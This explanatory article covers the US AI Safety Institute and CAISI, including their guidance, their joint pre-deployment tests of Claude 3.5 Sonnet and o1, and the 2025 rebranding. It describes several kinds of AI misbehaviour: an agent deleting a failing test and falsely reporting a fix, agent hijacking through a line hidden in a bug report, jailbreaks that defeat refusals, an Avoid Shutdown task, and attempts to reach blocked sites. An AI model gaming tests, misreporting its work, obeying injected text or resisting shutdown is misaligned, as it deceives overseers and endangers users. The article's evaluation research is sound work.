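# Alignment research at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor CAISI

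## What the US AI Safety Institute was set up to do, 2023–2024

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies building them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the center's releases. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

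The center has tested AI models under all three of its names. Much less of its work has concerned alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend when nobody is attacking or misusing it. Alignment researchers study whether, why and how systems come to pursue unintended aims, and how to prevent this. The institute's founding documents and first appointments show how much alignment research people expected it to do.

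### An agency that measures and does not regulate

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE. The agency specializes in measurement. Its *General Information* page, archived in 2013, listed atomic clocks, electronic health records and computer chips among the things that rely on its work, and gave its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

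NIST does not regulate industries, so its guidance takes effect when others choose to rely on it. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, discussed this in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the institute's guidance and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that they followed it. Kelly agreed, and had just made a similar point about the federal government as a possible buyer. Testing also depended on developers agreeing to hand over their unreleased models, and Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute. The institute ran joint tests with Britain's AI Safety Institute later that year.

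### Four kinds of AI testing

Governments do several different things under the heading of AI safety, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a software company gives an AI agent (a model with tools and permission to take a series of actions toward a goal) the job of maintaining its payment system. The agent reads bug reports, edits code and runs tests to check it.

A *capability evaluation* measures what the agent can do when asked. For example, testers put the agent on a practice network, tell it to break into a server, and count how often it succeeds.

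In *safeguard testing*, testers try to get past the agent's refusals. They pose as criminals and ask for code that would skim a little money from every payment. When the agent refuses, they rephrase the request, claim to be police officers, or ask again in another language.

*Security against outside attackers* concerns people who are neither the agent's developer nor its user. To test for one such attack, called agent hijacking, a tester hides a line in a bug report telling the agent to send the company's passwords to an unknown address, then watches whether the agent obeys. This category also includes protecting the model's files from theft.

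*Alignment research* studies how AI agents misbehave on their own, without a criminal or a thief being involved. For example, a company asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail, and the agent deletes the test and reports that it has fixed the bug. A propensity evaluation measures how often an agent does this kind of thing without being told to. Researchers may also build a model organism by training a copy of the agent to delete tests whenever it appears to be unobserved, then check whether their detection methods catch it. They can also study causes and remedies. Perhaps the developer's training rewarded every passing test, however the agent got it to pass, and a different reward might remove the habit.

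Capability is easily confused with propensity. Testers who instruct an agent to deceive its supervisors, and then score the deception, learn whether it can deceive them but not whether it would do so without being told to. An agent that lies skillfully on request might be honest in ordinary work, where a much less skilled liar might lie all the time.

### The executive order of October 2023

The institute got its first tasks from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (*Federal Register*, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce a set of guidelines. NIST had to write companions for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework and its Secure Software Development Framework. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks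 for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, it had to draw up procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help provide environments for these tests.

Most of that is capability evaluation and safeguard testing. Some passages of Biden's order came closer to alignment. Its definition of red-teaming included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would cover the agent that deletes its tests. Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful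 cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden also required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST had written guidance, those reports had to include any tests the company had run for "self-replication or propagation", along with tests on biological weapons, software exploits and influence over real or virtual events. The provisional threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Kelly said most models then on the market had used up to about 10^25 operations.

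So the government's list included loss of human control from the start, but as a capability. A model meets the definition through "high levels of performance" at evading oversight, and a self-replication test also measures what a model can do. Neither passage told NIST to find out whether models tend to deceive people without being asked to. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department from NIST, and Kelly said in July 2024 that the rules for them were still unfinished.

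### Founding, money and first leaders

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute in the same week as the order, while Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The department gave it three tasks: helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The term "emerging AI risks" is broad enough to include misalignment.

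Funding for the institute did not come until March 2024. The appropriations bill for that fiscal year included "up to $10 million", which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* described as a down payment. Biden signed the spending package that month, the news site Ripon Advance reported. The $10 million was a fraction of what Britain gave its own institute.

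Raimondo had named the first two leaders on February 7. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had helped produce the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to TIME. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly called the executive order's tasks the institute's "first priority". Those tasks focused heavily on capabilities, and with such a small staff and budget, putting them first largely determined what the institute would work on.

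A day later Raimondo launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which companies, universities and civil society groups would help with the work. The law firm Mintz (2024) dates the launch to February 8 and counts more than 200 members. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reports that NIST picked them from over 600 interested organizations. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* lists what they would work on: guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for synthetic content. By July there were 280 members. The task forces Kelly mentioned at that time dealt with biosecurity, safeguards and risk mitigations, and getting organizations to adopt NIST's risk framework. Neither list includes alignment, though "safety" is broad enough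 that a member could have worked on it under that heading.

### The strategic vision of May 2024

On May 21, 2024, the institute published a strategic vision. NIST summed up its philosophy in two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practices, and support the institutions and coordination that the field needed.

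The institute coordinated through the consortium and a network of safety institutes in allied countries. This was diplomatic and organizational work, so it falls under none of the four kinds of testing. Kelly's explanation in July is the best guide to the other two goals, since she divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research.

She used "testing" to mean running suites of evaluations on new models before release. She focused on the dangers of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so this testing was mainly capability evaluation. The goal of spreading good practices included guidance on how to evaluate a model, which protections to add, and how to check that they work. This guidance covered both capability evaluation and safeguard testing. The goal also included labeling and detecting synthetic content, another subject outside all four kinds.

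Alignment work was most likely to fall under research, which was part of the goal of advancing the science. Kelly said that government bodies do not usually combine testing, guidance and research, and justified doing so by the number of open questions about "how these models work, why they produce some of the outputs they do", and which safeguards are most effective. Any serious investigation of why a model produces unwanted outputs is a study of the causes of misalignment.

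Allen pressed Kelly on why a standards agency should do fundamental research. She answered that research, testing and guidance should inform one another, and accepted his description of the research as aimed at the guidance. That left less room for alignment research than there seemed to be, because researchers whose job is to support guidance on weapons and cyberattacks have little reason to work on alignment unless someone decides to write guidance on that too.

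### An alignment researcher as head of AI safety

Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, could have led such work. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that Raimondo named him to the post on April 16, 2024. He had spent years on the problem behind the deleted test, which is how to train a system toward what people actually want when the training signal only roughly represents it.

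Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly, so human judgment replaces a hand-written objective. One weakness is that the model learns to produce what looks good to the judges, whether or not it is good. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical work on aligning future systems. His research there included how to make a model report what it knows when no human can check the answer. He also started a project, outside the AI companies, to evaluate their leading models. It became part of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

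Some news outlets saw the appointment as a sign of the institute's outlook. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him a "doomer" in its headline and noted that he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50%.

The Department of Commerce praised Christiano for inventing an alignment technique, but the job it described was mostly evaluating capabilities. According to its press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, the most advanced ones, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute guidance on such tests and on measures to reduce risk. These "risk mitigations" could include alignment methods, and the press release is limited evidence of what he ended up doing.

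### The guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1

The US AI Safety Institute released its first major guidance on July 26, 2024, the last day of the 270-day period Biden had set. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) was a draft for public comment. It was written mainly for "initial developers", the companies that first build a foundation model, because they have the most influence over what the model can do, who can access it and which safeguards it has. The draft contains seven objectives and 21 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents that a company could share to show it had followed the practice.

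Before training a model, a company following the draft would write threat profiles, each combining a dangerous capability, a type of attacker and a malicious task, and decide how much risk it would accept for each. It would estimate the planned model's abilities from those of similar existing models. If the finished model would be too easy to steal, the company would adjust or halt development until it had addressed the risk of theft.

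The institute recommended that, once the model existed, the company start with automated tests that needed few resources and use more intensive tests wherever the results were inconclusive or hinted at danger. Testers should allow for the chance that a real attacker would put more effort into getting results out of the model than the testers had. To justify claiming that attackers were unlikely to get past the safeguards, the company should check that a well-resourced, independent red team had tried and failed. After release, the company should watch for misuse, protect employees and outside researchers who reported problems, and publish regular reports.

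The institute issued a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. It kept the seven objectives and reworded them:

| Objective, July 2024 | Objective, January 2025 | Kind of testing involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | Capability evaluation (forecasts) |
| Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | None directly |
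| Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Security against outside attackers |
| Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Capability evaluation and safeguard testing |
| Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Safeguard testing |
| Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | None directly |
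| Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | None directly |

Alignment research is missing from the right-hand column because of how the institute defined misuse risk. The first draft defined it as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm", so every threat profile needs a malicious person. No profile would describe the coding agent that deletes its tests, because its user has no malicious intent and made an ordinary request.

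In the section on scope, the institute also explicitly excluded bias, discrimination, hallucination and some other risks to public safety, and referred readers to more general guides such as the AI Risk Management Framework. An endnote adds that the document "also does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety." The guidance covers only harm that some person intends, so misaligned behavior falls outside it. The institute did not define "accidental", and the word arguably doesn't describe an agent that deceives its operators, but such deception is still outside the guidance if no person intends the harm.

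The institute copied Biden's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the clause about evading human control, into the first of these drafts. In its own list of misuse risks, it wrote only that models might "aid deception and obfuscation", alongside weapons, cyberattacks and abusive imagery. Biden's wording left open who does the evading, and one obvious reading was that a model could escape its operators' control, whereas the institute's list described a model helping someone else to deceive. In January 2025 the institute dropped that item from the list as well, but still quoted the original definition in a footnote.

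The institute did draw on alignment research, citing a 2024 survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, for two points about how hard it is to understand and measure what models can do. It also suggested training that lowers a model's "propensity to produce harmful output". Its examples were removing dangerous knowledge or capabilities and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, both of which are safeguards against malicious users.

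The institute could have widened the scope in its second draft, but it expanded the guidance in other ways instead. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, had asked it not to focus only on initial developers. The institute kept them as the main audience but added a section on eight other groups, from cloud providers and app stores to academics and the public. It also added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The draft cited a new authority, Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, which directed the institute by name to issue guidance on "risks to safety, security, and trustworthiness", a phrase not limited to misuse. The sentence about accidental harms stayed word for word, now in a footnote on the same page as the scope.

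NIST took comments on that version until March 15, 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute could still have written a separate guide to accidental harms, but when Allen asked Kelly in July 2024 what guidance would come next, she named synthetic content. The change of administration in January 2025 cannot explain why the institute's first guidance excluded alignment, because the first draft had already excluded it under the president who founded the institute, while an alignment researcher was its head of AI safety.

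## Joint testing with the United Kingdom, 2024

The US AI Safety Institute also began testing models while it was writing guidance for companies. In 2024 it published the results of two tests of unreleased models, which it ran with Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) under voluntary agreements.

### The agreements of April and August

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, share information and look into exchanging staff. The summary contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties.

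Those terms did not rule out alignment research. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that Raimondo promised work on "the full spectrum of risks", to both national security and society at large.

On August 29, the institute announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each set up a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. They also provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and on how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

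Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as not legally binding. In NIST's announcement, neither company committed to wait for the institute's results before releasing a model, or to act on those results.

### From prompt to score

In both published tests, the institutes ran the models mostly as agents. Their software sent the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with an action, such as a command. The software carried out the action on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent the updated prompt back to the model. This continued until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps.

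UK AISI's hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a string of characters (the flag) in a target system and the agent has to find it. The prompts contained little information. A typical one named the address where the flag was hidden and asked, "Can you find it?"

In a task called DNS Cache Poisoning, the agent had to corrupt the stored records that computers use to look up internet addresses, so that victims would be sent to a different machine. UK AISI's reviewers placed the task at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all ten automated attempts. With help from a human operator, it then found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan, but it could not carry the plan out.

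UK AISI reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. DNS Cache Poisoning counted as a failure because none of the ten attempts solved it. Claude solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), while the previous version of Claude solved four (29%).

The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It indicates how much a result might have changed if they had picked different tasks. For five successes in 14, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the two versions of Claude.

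### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic before it released the upgraded Claude on October 22, and they published their results on November 19. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three.

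Only the US institute published results on biology. It used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research. Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for analyzing DNA. It roughly matched the experts at reading tables from research papers and did much worse on figures, laboratory protocols and cloning. The questions covered ordinary research, and the institute noted that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons.

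To test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Claude solved 13 of them in at least one of ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 14. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

The US institute tested AI development with nine tasks from a public collection called MLAgentBench. In one, the agent had to train an image classifier to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The institute measured the result on data it had held back, then converted it to a common scale:

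score = (agent's result − baseline result) / (best human result − baseline result)

An agent scored 0% if it did not improve on the baseline, usually the starter code's performance, and 100% if it matched the best human entry on a public leaderboard. Claude averaged 57.3% (standard error 7.3 points), and its predecessor averaged 46.2% (standard error 5.3 points). The institute did not consider the difference statistically significant.

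The safeguard results were much clearer. The US institute gave Claude harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. An automated grader scored the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. When testers made the requests directly, 98% of replies scored 1. The testers then tried four jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With each of them, at least half of the replies scored 4 or 5.

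The grader was itself an unreleased version of Claude that did not refuse harmful requests. Staff had adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed acceptably with their own on 50 examples. They had graded those examples by intuition, without a written rubric, so the exact scores are less reliable than the large jump.

UK AISI got similar results with other methods. It reused an attack it had developed against the previous Claude. Under this attack, the new model complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The attack barely affected Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions, so it had not made the model less capable. A simple template also raised Claude's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes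 said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether Claude was safe to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited time and had spent much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the tasks. Users would probably find ways to get better results from the model. The institutes had also tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude, which made comparisons with OpenAI's models less reliable. NIST's shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, calls the findings "preliminary".

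### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published their second test on December 18. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered three of the four earlier subjects, leaving out safeguards. They did not explain why, but the version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so a safeguard test would have revealed less.

That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their agents to compensate, and said that a version better at using tools might score higher. The comparison models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

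Other US government agencies now took part in the testing. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The table gives the main scores from both tests, with the best comparison model in parentheses and one standard error after the ± sign where the institutes reported it.

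| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (Pass@10) | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45.0% ± 8.0 (35.0% ± 7.6) |
| Hacking, non-expert level (Pass@10) | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level (Pass@10) | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | US | 57.3% ± 7.3 (46.2% ± 5.3) | 47.7% ± 4.0 (48.7% ± 6.9) |
| Software engineering (average success) | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
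| General reasoning (average success) | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The main advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. Elsewhere it performed about as well as the other models or somewhat worse. Another reason the apprentice-level figure is uncertain is that the technical report gives o1's score as 46% in its opening list of findings and 36% in the detailed results. NIST used 36% in its summary.

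In biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five question sets and about level with them on the fifth, which covered tables. It matched the experts on cloning when the US institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The institute also rewrote 200 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences without the answer choices. Most models then did worse, which suggests they had been getting some questions right by eliminating wrong options.

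Claude's average score on MLAgentBench varied with the test setup. The same model averaged 57.3% in November and 48.6% in December. In between, the US institute changed the number of attempts, the time limits and the rules for submitting an answer, and its December results covered one fewer task. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that their standard errors did not include the effect of changing the agent's design.

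### What the tests measured

Neither report included tests for deception, sabotage or hidden aims. The biology and cyber tests assessed capabilities that could be misused, and the jailbreak tests in November assessed safeguards.

The tests of software and AI development were also capability evaluations, because the institutes told the agent what to achieve and scored how well it did. This subject had the most room for alignment testing, since an agent that trains models or repairs code has many chances to cheat, cut corners or quietly do something else. The institutes said they ran the tests mainly because the results would help people follow the pace of AI progress, and because a model that was harmless in itself might help someone build a more dangerous one.

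UK AISI's tests of o1 included a task called Avoid Shutdown, in which the agent had to make sure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the agent itself had been shut down. An adversary might try to stop this by ending the programs the agent had started. On average, o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Claude in 21%. Despite the task's name, these scores measure capability, not propensity, because UK AISI assigned the goal. A propensity evaluation would give the agent an unrelated job, let it discover that a shutdown was coming, and observe what it did.

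UK AISI noted some behavior that nobody had asked for. In a task that involved removing duplicates from a large set of sentences, Claude tended to try a plausible solution immediately instead of experimenting first. In the cyber tests, the agent sometimes "tried to access blocked sites". UK AISI listed these attempts among the agent's limitations, alongside a faulty Python tool. An alignment researcher would want to know how often the agent tried and whether it knew that the sites were off limits. The attempts may have been innocent, since an agent can easily request a page without knowing that it is blocked.

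Pass@10 is also a better measure of misuse risk than of misalignment. A criminal can try ten times and needs only one attempt to work. Someone who relies on an agent for everyday work needs to know how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, which Pass@10 doesn't show. The institutes also reported average success per attempt, but this still measured success at an assigned task.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on the day of o1's release, described research on monitoring the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of deception. It mentioned the institutes' tests of o1 but did not include the results. The institutes' two reports name the subjects they covered, and deception is not among them. The institutes may have done more than they published, since UK AISI kept its biology findings private. The US institute's next published experiments, in January 2025, were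 on agent hijacking.

### The TRAINS taskforce and the international network

The US institute launched two larger collaborations in November 2024. One was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, along with ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The members were to develop new evaluations and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. One stated purpose was to prevent adversaries from misusing American technology.

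These agencies had expertise and secret information about weapons that the institute lacked, so the taskforce strengthened the institute's tests of dangerous capabilities. Alignment was not among the taskforce's named subjects. The taskforce survived the change of administration and, by May 2026, included more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

The other collaboration was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Raimondo announced it in Seoul in May 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). It first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's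 three priorities as synthetic content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried joint testing that autumn on Llama 3.1 405B, a publicly available model from Meta. NIST described the exercise as a way to learn how to run benchmarks together, and acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to produce new findings. The April memorandum had called for this kind of test on a "publicly accessible model".

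In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the members' first points of agreement under the new name, which were about method. For example, evaluators should state their objectives, report their uncertainty and make their work repeatable. These rules would improve tests for deception as much as tests of hacking, but they don't commit anyone to running them. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American center said it took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian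 influence".

The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first best-practice guide, written for outside evaluators. It planned to address the capabilities of AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A US–UK technology deal of September 2025 changed the partnership between the two institutes in a similar way. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* describes their new shared mission as "to promote secure AI innovation", partly through best practices in measurement and standards. The institutes continued to test models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

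## From safety institute to standards center, January to July 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The Department of Commerce had set up the US AI Safety Institute separately, so the revocation did not undo its creation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The revocation did cancel the order's instructions to NIST and its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which had included evading human control. On January 23, Trump signed a new order calling for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. For most of the months in between, the institute's staff did not know what would happen to them.

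### Staff cuts that mostly did not happen

Elizabeth Kelly left on February 5, after a year as director. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright", but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for it were unclear. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head.

The administration then kept the institute out of the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11. Officials canceled trips for institute staff and for others from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. Days later Britain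 renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on societal issues such as bias and disinformation.

The most serious threat came on February 19, when NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025), which described the institute as "gutted". The cuts targeted probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or so of a federal job, who are much easier to fire than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation because it was so new. Some NIST employees received verbal notice that day, but officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

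NIST fired 73 probationary employees on March 3. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in offices handling semiconductor subsidies and that none were technical staff. Three days later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) concluded that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition".

The institute was probably not singled out for its subject. The cuts began with a memo from the government's personnel office suggesting that all federal agencies consider firing probationary employees. The office later added a paragraph saying it was not directing them to do so. The Paris cancellations are better evidence of a deliberate change in policy, though they also affected officials from outside the institute.

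People who defended the institute in February said little about alignment. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, who heads the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". They may have chosen arguments they thought a Republican administration would accept, but they accurately described the institute's published work, which was mostly about dangerous capabilities.

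### New wording for the consortium

In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium a revised research agreement. NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

The consortium had not announced alignment as one of its subjects, so NIST did not cancel any known alignment project by changing these words. But a member could most easily have proposed one under the heading "AI safety." The consortium's public description changed more slowly. After the institute was renamed in June, Tech Policy Press found that the consortium still described its purpose as developing "science-based and empirically backed guidelines and standards" for measuring AI.

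FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to tell what difference the new agreement made. In May 2026 the agency renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and announced six task groups: testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, measurement science, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" that August. Alignment again had no group of its own, though it could fit under testing or risks.

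### The statement of June 3

Politicians had been discussing new names for the institute for months. In February, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The administration considered a name that kept the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the center's responsibilities would stay largely the same.

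Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3. He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of the institute, which could not regulate anyone and had published only voluntary guidance.

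At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had praised NIST scientists' understanding of AI and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach, in which America would set standards that the rest of the world followed. The June statement kept CAISI inside NIST and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It also gave CAISI six duties, which the table compares with the closest work the US AI Safety Institute had been doing.

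| CAISI's duties, June 2025 | Closest earlier work | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance on misuse, and standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Security stays, but safety disappears |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tests of their unreleased models | Agreements now extend to evaluators, and tests focus on "demonstrable risks" |
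| Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and international competition | No close equivalent | New |
| Assess adversaries' systems for security vulnerabilities, malign foreign influence and backdoors | No close equivalent | New |
| Coordinate with other agencies on evaluation methods and tests | The TRAINS Taskforce | Largely the same |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Chairing the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Still international, with a different purpose |

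The change in outlook is clearest in CAISI's international duty. In 2024, according to NIST, the network's members agreed on four areas of collaboration, including AI safety research, best practices for testing, and common ways of interpreting test results. Lutnick instead wanted CAISI to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. But CAISI stayed in the network, and the technical work there continued.

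### "Demonstrable risks"

Lutnick's department told CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Kelly had emphasized the same three dangers in July 2024, so the examples did not change the direction of the testing. The word "demonstrable" was new, and the department did not define it.

A risk is demonstrable, in the ordinary sense, if someone can produce evidence of it. Testers do this when they watch an agent break into a server on a practice network. They can also do it for some kinds of misalignment, for example by recording how often a coding agent deletes a failing test. The word is harder to apply to dangers that nobody has observed yet, which are the subject of much alignment research, including Paul Christiano's theoretical work on future systems.

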